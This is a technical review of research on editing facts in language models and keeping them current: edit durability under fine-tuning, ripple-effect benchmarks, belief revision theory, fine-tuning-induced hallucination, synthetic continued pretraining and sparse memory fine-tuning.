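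These edits are so implausible that it is reasonable for a model that can check its own answers to reject them. After an edit made the Persian king Darius III the spouse of the mythical Greek king Atreus, the model's answer gave the new fact, followed by a note that no historical record supported it. A true update, such as a new prime minister, would conflict with less of what the model learned in training, so failures on zsRE may overstate the problem for ordinary updates.

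### Do edits survive later fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune a model after changing its facts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested whether the edits survive this. They edited several models, then trained them on everyday reasoning questions unrelated to the edited facts. Some runs updated all the weights, while others used LoRA or DoRA, which leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones. The table shows reliability in per cent for 1,000 zsRE edits, giving the LoRA and DoRA results as a range.

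| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA or DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5–85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 81.7–84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5–45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5–55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.0–46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5–51.5 | 24.4 |

MEND's edits faded too. With DoRA, its reliability fell from 71.2% to 53.0% on Llama 2 and from 82.2% to 63.4% on Llama 3.1.

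AlphaEdit usually lost more edits in later training than MEMIT did, and Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because of how it protects old facts. It writes new facts into directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, and later training can overwrite those directions without raising its own loss. Full fine-tuning erased almost none of the edits in GPT-J but most of those in Llama 2, so whether edits survive depends as much on the model as on the editing method.

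Edits can fade when a model is fine-tuned, which could be useful for removing false facts that someone has planted. But fine-tuning doesn't reliably restore the original answer. In one case, an edit changed a man's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compares how well edits and facts learned in original training survive fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang chose 50 facts that Llama 3 8B knew with confidence, replaced each with a false one until every edit succeeded, and then trained the model to follow instructions. Afterwards, the model still gave the new answer for 37.4% of ROME edits, 63.4% of edits made by fine-tuning a single layer, and 81.5% of edits made by MALMEN, a learned editor like MEND. By comparison, it kept 82–83% of 100 other facts from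 its original training.

MALMEN's edits therefore look as durable as original knowledge, but Wen and Zhang point out that the losses happened at different times. The original facts dropped from 100% to about 80% during editing and hardly changed during the later training, which is when MALMEN's edits lost their 18.5 points.

Further training can undo an edit even when the edited model gives the new answer a high probability. GPT-2 XL originally gave "Microsoft" a probability of 0.258 as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. A ROME edit raised "Apple" to 0.992. Wen and Zhang then trained the model on web text from which they had removed every passage containing the prompt's keywords. Before the first pass through this text ended, "Intel" had become more probable than "Apple", and "Microsoft" never returned to the top three.

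Wen and Zhang suggest that further training erases edits more easily than original facts because an edit changes a few layers using one wording, while original training spreads a fact across many layers and wordings. If so, edits should last better when further training leaves the edited layers unchanged. When they trained only the layers after layer 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48, edits to an early layer lasted as well as original facts. The fewest edits survived when the trained layers were centred on the edited one.

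Cheng and colleagues seem to report the opposite, probably because of a mistaken number. For Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, they report a reliability of 90.6% after training all layers, 57.8% after training only the edited layers and 60.3% after training only the others. The suspect number is the 90.6%, which also appears among their results for GPT-2 XL. Their other results for Llama 2 with all layers trained are between 48.6% and 56.9%. Without the 90.6%, training fewer layers no longer seems to erase more edits. The 60.3% still shows that freezing the edited layers is not enough to protect the edits if training changes all the other layers.

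### Methods that stay stable for longer

Some methods limit accumulated damage much better than ROME or MEMIT. AlphaEdit preserved mathematical reasoning through 100 edits, but in Ikram and colleagues' test of 3,000 edits, it reduced Llama 3 8B's mathematics score by more than a third. UltraEdit and CrispEdit caused no such loss.

These results show that thousands of changes to the weights don't necessarily destroy a model. Ren and colleagues didn't test UltraEdit or CrispEdit, and they acknowledge that methods with better regularisation may work. A method can also look stable because its edits have little effect. Most of UltraEdit's edits failed in that test, so its stability is less impressive than CrispEdit's.

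No one has tested stability over UltraEdit's full 2 million edits. Neither study of fine-tuning after editing included UltraEdit or CrispEdit, so a developer who fine-tunes a model edited with either method would have to recheck the edited facts.

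## When one fact changes, which others should change?

In 2023 Lionel Messi left the football club Paris Saint-Germain (PSG) for Inter Miami. The edit that updates a model is (Lionel Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain → Inter Miami). Some other facts follow logically from this edit and what the model already stores about the two clubs. For example, Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer, so Messi now does too. Other facts only become more likely. Messi probably lives in Florida now, but the edit doesn't guarantee it. Many other facts must stay the same, including who Messi's mother is, where he was born and that he played for PSG in 2022.

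Researchers call the changes that spread from an edit "ripple effects", whether or not they are wanted. A method may fail to change a related fact that clearly should change, such as the league. In other cases, such as Messi's home, people may not agree on whether the fact should change, so a low score is only weak evidence against the method.

### The first measurements

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that uses six kinds of question to test facts up to two steps away from an edit. It has 4,000 edits: 2,000 recent additions to Wikidata, 1,000 false statements about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

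| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | Carminowe's profession is a profession of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
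| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with up to 20 billion weights. They counted only edits that had worked and left out questions that relied on facts the model didn't know. Average scores still ranged from 38% to 66%. The edited models did well on questions that used aliases, answering at least 86.8% correctly in every setting. They did much worse on logical generalisation, especially for popular subjects. GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has more related facts that need to change.

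The edits often changed the model's answers about related facts without making them correct. Of 200 wrong answers from a ROME-edited LLaMA model, only 20.5% were the old answer. Another 45% were non-answers such as "unknown", and the rest named something else or were unrelated text. Prompting the unedited model with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, scored 29 points higher than ROME.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contains questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts. One question is which city is home to the headquarters of the employer of the creator of WALL-E, the film character. The original answer is Emeryville, where the film studio Pixar is based. The edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The answer should then be Beijing, because Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow.

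The table gives results for GPT-J on 3,000 such cases, in per cent. Each case had three versions of the question, and counted as correct if the model answered at least one of them correctly.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chain questions | Chain questions, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

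The first row shows that GPT-J could answer fewer than half of the original questions even before editing, although Zhong and colleagues had chosen chains in which it could recall every fact. Editing then removed most of that ability.

The benchmark also has 1,868 questions about real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as a new British prime minister. MEND did much better on these when the model reasoned in writing, scoring 38.2%. The unedited model scored 46.8% on the old facts. ROME scored 11.3% and MEMIT 4.8%.

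Zhong and colleagues also proposed MeLLo, which stores the edits as sentences outside the model. The model splits a question into smaller ones, drafts an answer to each and checks the draft against the most relevant stored sentence. With GPT-J, MeLLo correctly answered 38.9% of the questions about false edits when it stored one case at a time, but only 14.2% when it stored all 3,000, where the right sentence is harder to find. With the stronger GPT-3.5 and all the real changes stored, it correctly answered 85.5% of the questions about those changes.

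### Newer tests and repairs

These models are old, but newer ones have the same trouble. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniEdit*, built a benchmark of 311,000 entries from Wikidata, covering 25 fields from biology to law-like social subjects. Its questions combine difficulties that earlier benchmarks tested separately, so one question might reverse the edited relation, use an alias and add another step. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

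| Method | Edited fact | Rewordings and consequences | Other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| New fact in the prompt | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

The edits insert true facts, so the unedited model already answers about half of the questions correctly. ROME did not improve on that score, and AlphaEdit raised it by about three points. The two methods that spread the new fact best also changed the most answers that should have stayed the same.

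One remedy is to work out the consequences first and then edit them in too. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, searched Wikidata for relations that regularly go together, which gave 3,120 candidate rules. A language model judged how generally each rule holds, and people made a final selection. One rule is that a person's mother is the spouse of the person's father. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, ChainEdit works as follows:

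1. Find the rules that the relation "father" triggers.
2. Ask the model who Carol's spouse is. Suppose it answers "Mary".
3. Write the derived fact (Alice, mother, Mary).
4. Edit both facts into the weights together.

On Llama 3 8B, adding ChainEdit to MEMIT raised logical generalisation on RippleEdits from 18.6% to 58.7%. Reliability fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, but a variant of MEMIT that handles several edits to one subject better avoided most of that loss. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the low scores without ChainEdit, because the variant alone still scored only 33.1% when Dong and colleagues put the linking facts in the prompt.

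The improvement is partly due to how well the rules match the benchmark, since Dong and colleagues mined them for the relations that RippleEdits tests. The rules also have exceptions. The rule about mothers gives the wrong answer for anyone whose father has remarried. Another rule, that siblings have the same father, can lead to two conflicting changes. If an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, either Alice's father becomes Carol's or Carol's father becomes Alice's. ChainEdit records both options and leaves the choice to the user.

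RippleEdits has a similar problem. In the Prince example, Prince's mother stays the same. But under one of Cohen and colleagues' rules for writing test questions, siblings share a mother, so Carminowe's mother should change to match Prince's.

Adding more edits also puts more neighbouring facts at risk. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Facts whose keys were close to that of the edited fact were more likely to be damaged.

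Their method, JNO, therefore plans the whole neighbourhood of an edit before touching the weights. It lists the facts that should change and those that should stay. For each fact i that should change, with key kᵢ and new answer oᵢ, it then chooses the value vᵢ that the edited layer should return, by minimising

Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term makes the new answers likely. The second keeps each value near the layer's current output, more strictly when dᵢ is high, which means that kᵢ points in nearly the same direction as the key of a protected fact, or nearly the opposite direction. The third discourages very different values for keys that are close together, where sᵢⱼ is large, because one matrix has to produce both values and can separate similar keys only by changing a lot. If the planned values still don't make the new answers likely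 enough, JNO rejects the edit. Otherwise it applies an update like AlphaEdit's.

On Llama 3 8B, JNO beat AlphaEdit on both ripple measures, scoring 72.1% against 60.5% for logical generalisation and 72.4% against 55.7% for relation specificity. Its reliability was slightly lower, at 96.2% against 99.2%, partly because it refused 3.7% of the edits. Without refusals, it still beat AlphaEdit, with 66.4% for logical generalisation and 66.5% for relation specificity.

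Huang and colleagues gave every method in this comparison the same neighbourhood, or list of consequences, to edit, so the test measures how well a method makes those edits, not whether it can find the consequences itself. The lists came from logical rules and a language model. In an audit of 200 edits from each of three benchmarks, about one neighbourhood in ten contained a mistake.

A list built from logical rules also misses unwanted changes to facts with no logical connection to the edit. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traced ripple effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal states. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, use those states to predict which facts an edit will disturb. Their method, CLaRE, runs the model on two facts and takes the state at the last token of each subject, from the last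 layer that causal tracing links to recall. It scores the pair by the cosine of the angle between the two states, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when they point the same way.

In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a score above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts in a collection of 11,427. In one cluster of closely linked facts, 87.9% of the links joined facts about different subjects. A check limited to facts about Winslet would miss most links of this kind.

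Baser and colleagues compared CLaRE's scores with how far the model's output for unedited facts moved after an edit. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation was on average 62.2% higher than with GradSim, an earlier predictor that compares gradients. For Llama 3, CLaRE's correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. These figures are probably too favourable, because the sample was chosen to cover a wide range of shifts, which tends to raise a correlation. A second analysis of what should be the same Llama 3 data gives only 0.62 to 0.71. CLaRE also doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. It can show an editor which facts to recheck, but someone still has to decide the right answers.

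### Belief revision in philosophy

Philosophers have studied this question for decades under the name of belief revision. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the classical account, known by their initials as AGM, in 1985. It treats a person's beliefs as a set of sentences in a formal language and assumes that the person believes everything that follows from them. If new information contradicts the set, the person first gives up enough old beliefs to remove the contradiction, then adds the new information and its consequences.

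Suppose someone believes that all Inter Miami players live in Florida and that Messi lives in Paris, and then learns that Messi plays for Inter Miami. They must give up one of the two old beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Under AGM, they should give up beliefs with as little explanatory power and information as possible. That probably favours keeping the general rule and dropping the belief that Messi lives in Paris, but philosophers have never agreed on a precise standard for such choices.

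AGM also treats belief as all or nothing, so it has no place for "Messi probably lives in Florida". Bayesian theories replace belief with a credence, a probability between 0 and 1, and update it by Bayes' rule. The credence in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H)·P(H) / P(E)

The standard argument for the Bayesian account is that someone who follows it can systematically make better predictions, such as bets, than others. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues therefore use it as their standard for language models in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). They list twelve open problems with editing, several of which would remain even if the editing method worked perfectly.

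Bayes' rule requires a starting credence, P(H), so the right conclusion depends on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with Carl Hempel's raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple should count as evidence that all ravens are black. How much it counts depends on how many objects remain unseen. Suppose that either all ravens are black or exactly one of N unseen objects is a raven of another colour, and that both are equally likely. Someone picks one of the N objects at random and finds a green apple. The credence that all ravens are black rises from 0.5 to N/(2N − 1), which is 1 if the apple was the only unseen object but only 0.50025 if there were 1,000.

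Two reasonable people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple, and so could two language models from the same edit. To judge whether a surprising answer is a mistake, a researcher would have to know what else the model believes. Hase and colleagues know of no earlier work on editing that had checked this.

New information can also leave several possibilities open. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian or both something else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it's unclear which of these worlds that is. A benchmark still needs one correct answer to "What is Obama's nationality?" Statements that only deny something often have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they could live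 at many other addresses.

Developers may also want a model to be completely corrigible, meaning that it accepts any change they make, however strange. To test that, they would have to edit its most basic beliefs, and the consequences of those edits are the hardest to work out. For example, if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. Nobody can specify the correct answers to questions like this, which a test would need.

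Finally, an edit usually consists of a claim, such as "the Space Needle is in London," with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A person who heard this would ask who said so and whether they meant the tower in Seattle. The source matters because a model should accept a correction from its developer but perhaps resist a false claim from an untrustworthy user. Editing benchmarks don't distinguish between these cases. Training a model on documents that fully describe an imagined world can supply some of the missing context.

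Even a realistic edit can have consequences that experts can't quantify. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but biologists may reasonably disagree about how much.

### One set of beliefs or many speakers?

All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs to revise. Its training text comes from millions of people who disagree, and predicting the next word often requires inferring what a particular writer would say. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a model therefore has no beliefs of its own and only represents those of whichever writer it is imitating. If so, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. A model continuing a match report from 2022 should still have Messi playing for PSG, because the reporter would have written that. So when an edit seems not to spread, the model could be correctly imitating a writer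 who didn't know the new fact.

The main counterargument is that developers also use human ratings to train chatbots to give truthful and consistent answers. Some philosophers think this is enough for a model to have beliefs. Hase and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows how far such training replaces imitation. A failed edit may therefore come from the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or imitation, and current tests can't distinguish these causes.

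### A test with a known right answer

With no answer key available, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which the right response to an edit can be calculated. They took people, places and relations from Wikidata and decided which relations depend on which, making a person's occupation, for example, depend on where they studied. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and trained a model with 83 million weights on them. The model learned more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

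A separate Bayesian model counted the same sentences. To find the probability of an occupation, it adds up over all the schools the person might have attended:

P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school)·P(school | person)

Suppose an edit raises the probability that someone attended an architecture school to 0.95 and leaves 0.05 for the school given before the edit. If 60% of the architecture school's students become architects and 10% of the other school's do, the probability that this person is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575.

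Hase and colleagues made 5,000 test edits to the language model with a small form of fine-tuning that performs about as well as ROME. For the edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the table shows how often the language model's answer matched the Bayesian model's, and the average gap between the two models' probabilities.

| Question | Match before | Match after | Gap before | Gap after |
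|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The dependent fact, same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The edited relation, another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The dependent relation, another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Every edit worked, and other subjects were almost unaffected, but the dependent fact hardly ever changed to match. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university. According to the Bayesian model, her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but in the language model it didn't. The edit also didn't carry over to the sentence stating that the new fact "is true".

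In this world we know which other facts should change, so the low score shows that the change didn't spread as it should. But the editing method may not be the only cause. The language model was tiny, and even before the edits it hadn't learned what words like "and" and "not" mean, so a larger model might do better.

The answer key is also exact only because Hase and colleagues chose the rules of their artificial world. Their Bayesian model calculates Coates's occupation from her university alone and doesn't use the sentences that state her occupation directly. In the real world, someone who had often read that Coates was a Hollywood producer would have little reason to doubt this after learning that she went to a different university.

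## Can more training or outside sources keep a model up to date?

A developer can update a model without calculating edits, either by training it further on new text or by leaving the weights alone and putting the new facts in the prompt.

Further training can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. Training changes the weights to reduce the error on the current text. If that text is all about 2026, training can make the model worse at naming Roman emperors, because the same weights are used for both and the measured error doesn't include the loss of older knowledge. Developers can counter this by mixing old text into the new training (replay), penalising large changes to the weights or freezing part of the network.

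### New facts at the expense of old ones

By 2023, John Schulman and other researchers suspected that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts would make it hallucinate, or state false information as fact, because such training encourages the model to give answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

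The researchers first tested which facts the model knew by asking each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt and the randomness of the answer. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Its test score peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned few of the unknown facts, and then fell as it learned the rest. A simple formula described the accuracy well, in per cent:

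accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

Here K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has fitted, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known facts and half is unknown, a model that has fitted all the known facts and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6% (36.9 + 3.65). Fitting the unknown half as well should lower the score to 36.4%.

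Accuracy fell most when every training fact was unknown to the model, from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On test questions that the original model had answered reliably, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on questions about relations absent from the training set, so learning where places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

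Gekhman and colleagues could prevent most of the damage by stopping training early, removing the unknown facts or replacing their answers with "I don't know". None of these helps a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts.

### Why similar names interfere

The effect also occurs in newer models, but later work points to a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model's accuracy on other facts it already knew reached 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

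Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations: the model might have learned to guess, as Gekhman and colleagues had concluded; it might have run out of capacity; or the new facts might have interfered with old facts that had similar internal representations. To distinguish between these, they taught the model which country each of a set of invented places was in. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Two intermediate types replaced one or two tokens of a city-like name with random ones. The table gives results for 10,000 new facts of each type. Similarity is the average cosine between the model's internal states for the invented names and those for real cities, measured before fine-tuning.

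| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on old facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, the loss was 39 points for city-like names and at most 4 for random identifiers. The model learned every new fact in both cases. This is good evidence that interference caused the loss, because a habit of guessing or a lack of capacity should have caused a similar loss whatever the names looked like.

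The key-value view of memory explains how it could arise. Suppose the network stores each fact by linking a key k for the subject to a direction u for the answer. A small training step on a new fact then adds approximately

ΔW = η(u_new − ū)k_newᵀ

where η is the step size and ū is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. For an old subject with key k_old, the score of an answer y changes by

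η·(u_y·(u_new − ū))·(k_new·k_old)

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Suppose all keys have length 1, and learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" by 10 for Bergadena. If Milan's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, the score of "Greece" also rises by 7 for Milan. If the score of "Italy" stays the same, the model will now place Milan in Greece unless "Italy" was more than 7 points ahead.

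The shifts from many new facts partly cancel, but the typical size of the total still grows with the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps. A hundred times as many facts with the same average squared overlap would therefore disturb an old fact about ten times as much. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which kinds of names cause more forgetting. It doesn't predict the exact losses. Reducing the overlap from 0.71 to 0.45 should reduce the typical disturbance by only about a third, but with a million facts the loss fell by about nine-tenths.

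This is bad news for routine updates, because new politicians and companies usually have names that resemble existing ones. But Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to reduce the damage, called self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. As training continued on all the facts, they penalised the model for moving away from the copy's predictions:

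loss = error on the training answers + λ·KL(copy ‖ model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Penalties on changes to the weights worked much less well, leaving accuracy on old facts at 78–84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

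Freezing parts of the network was less useful. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention blocks, the model retained old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward blocks produced nearly the same learning and forgetting as training the whole network.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, nevertheless found signs of the damage in the model's attention. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught a model some of these facts before fine-tuning. When every fine-tuning example about one type of fact, such as subjects of study, was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The model also paid less attention to the person's name when it answered. Adding a few known facts near the end of training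 restored much of both the attention and the accuracy.

The two accounts are compatible because attention scores depend on the states that enter the attention block. Changes in the feed-forward blocks can therefore weaken attention to a name without changing the attention weights. Both studies also found that surface form matters. In Dang and colleagues' tests, the damage spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training questions rather than to those with a similar meaning.

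### Going over all the facts again

Editing studies had long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline because later edits erased earlier ones. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang et al., the group behind the Mirage study, blame much of this on the order of training. Researchers usually trained a model on one fact until the model had learned it, then went on to the next without revisiting earlier facts. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through all the facts several times and changes the model a little with each pass.

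Yang et al. compared the two procedures using the fine-tuning method FT-M and 1,000 zsRE edits, keeping the other settings the same. The models generated their answers freely. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Reliability, one fact at a time | Reliability, repeated passes | Generalisation, one fact at a time | Generalisation, repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 99.7 | 67.2 | 91.8 |
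| Mistral 7B | 41.1 | 100.0 | 24.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.7 | 99.8 | 34.6 | 77.6 |

To find out which edits were lost, they divided the 1,000 facts for Llama 3 into five groups. After training on one fact at a time, the model still gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. With repeated passes through the facts, it gave the new answer for 97–99% of every group. A change to the weights that helps with one fact but harms another doesn't last, because the model trains on the harmed fact again and the weights move back.

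Repeated passes alone did not protect the model's other abilities. Llama 3's average on five general tests fell from 57.3 to 39.3. Yang et al. reduced this loss by using several facts in each training step and training only one carefully chosen part of the network. They tried 160 parts of Llama 3, and almost all of them could store the new answers. This fits the earlier finding that edits work in many layers, regardless of causal tracing results. They chose W₂ in layer 22, where training did little harm to general abilities.

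The resulting method, LocFT-BF, reached 99.0% reliability and 75.8% generalisation after 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, while the next-best method, RLEdit, reached 66.7% and 59.4%. With LocFT-BF, Llama 3's general-ability average stayed at 57.0. LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per edit, compared with 12.3 for AlphaEdit. After 100,000 edits to the much larger Qwen2.5 72B, reliability was 99.8%, but generalisation was only 57.6% and the general-ability average fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

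The comparison isn't quite equal, because LocFT-BF can train on every fact repeatedly, while sequential editors usually process each batch once. When a new fact arrives, the developer has to add it to the stored collection and fine-tune again, which is practical if each run is quick. At 0.27 seconds per fact, 100,000 facts would take about seven and a half hours on the smaller model. The main tests also didn't measure portability, so a model could give nearly all the new answers and still fail to reason with them.

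### Rewriting the source text

Much new information arrives as reports, manuals or books rather than short questions and answers. Developers can use these texts for continued pretraining, which is further training on the next-token task. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies suggest the main difficulty, which is that a model may be unable to recall a fact it has seen in only one wording.

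Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, dealt with this by having GPT-4 write many new texts about the same material. Their procedure, EntiGraph, works as follows:

1. A language model reads a document and lists the people, places and concepts in it.
2. For pairs and triples of these items, it writes a discussion of how they are related in the document.
3. The model that needs the knowledge trains on these discussions, with some general web text mixed in to limit forgetting.

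They started with 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and produced 455 million tokens of discussion. They then tested Llama 3 8B on 4,609 questions, each with four possible answers.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5 |
| Training on EntiGraph text | 56.2 |
| Retrieval from the original texts | 60.4 |
| EntiGraph training and retrieval | 62.6 |

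Training on the original texts alone made the model worse. Paraphrases helped, but each additional one soon helped less, as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also notes in its account of the experiment.

EntiGraph improves recall without adding information from outside the documents. For example, one page may connect a dentist with a town, and another may connect the town with a trial. A model trained on those pages might learn both links but not the one between the dentist and the trial, which EntiGraph would write out. If each new text has probability *a* of supplying a missing link, the chance that it is still missing after *t* texts is (1 − *a*)ᵗ. With *a* = 1%, this falls to 37% after 100 texts and under 1% after 500. With *a* = 0.01%, it is still 95% after 500. Accuracy should therefore rise quickly at first, as the likelier links are supplied, then slow down and level off when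 the only links still missing are those the source can't supply.

GPT-4 might also have added knowledge from its own training to the texts it wrote. But without access to the documents, it scored only 51.3% on the questions, less than the smaller Llama model that learned from those texts. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the documents.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to study each document. It might propose a timeline, a set of questions or an analogy, and then write it. They tested this on SimpleWikiQA, a set of 3,449 hard questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Each method they compared generated about 4 billion words from the relevant articles, except simple repetition, which used the articles themselves. The scores are for Llama 3.1 8B.

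| Training text | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 |
| Active Reading | 66.3 |

The generated questions covered slightly more of the test answers than Active Reading's texts did, so missing facts don't explain why the questions worked less well. Active Reading's texts were more varied, which Lin and colleagues think is the main reason it worked better. Using a larger model to write the texts didn't help. Texts from a 70-billion-weight model gave a score of 62.3%, slightly below the score from the 8-billion-weight model's own texts.

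Active Reading matched the 65.9% that the same model scored without this training but with the right article in its prompt. A larger model trained to follow instructions made much better use of the article, scoring 90.6%. On questions about companies' financial reports, Active Reading reached 26.8%, below the 44.4% that the small model scored with the reports in its prompt. Many of those questions required reasoning as well as recall.

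Adding more articles to the training set reduced accuracy on the original questions. When asked who received a particular engineering award in 2010, one model answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. Lin and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by raising the learning rate and mixing in a much larger amount of general web text. The web text preserved the model's other knowledge and, for unclear reasons, also helped it learn the articles.

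They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting model, WikiExpert, answered 23.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, up from 7.3%, and beat a Llama model with 405 billion weights (17.1%). But the extra training covered 8 trillion tokens, more than half of the roughly 15 trillion in Llama 3's first training. Wikipedia had been part of that first training, so the result shows better recall of familiar material rather than learning of recent events.

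### Giving facts their own memory

Another approach is to give a model a separate place for facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), several members of the Active Reading team used a model with a memory layer in place of one feed-forward block. The layer holds a very large table of keys and values, and the model uses only a few entries for each token. For each batch of new facts, the researchers identified the entries that the model used unusually often compared with ordinary text, and trained only those.

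After the model learned new facts through sparse memory fine-tuning, its score on Natural Questions fell by 11%. For the same amount of learning, the score fell by 71% with LoRA and by 89% with full fine-tuning. Sparse memory fine-tuning interferes less with what the model already knows, but the memory is still a set of trained numbers, and nobody can simply look up a fact and rewrite it.

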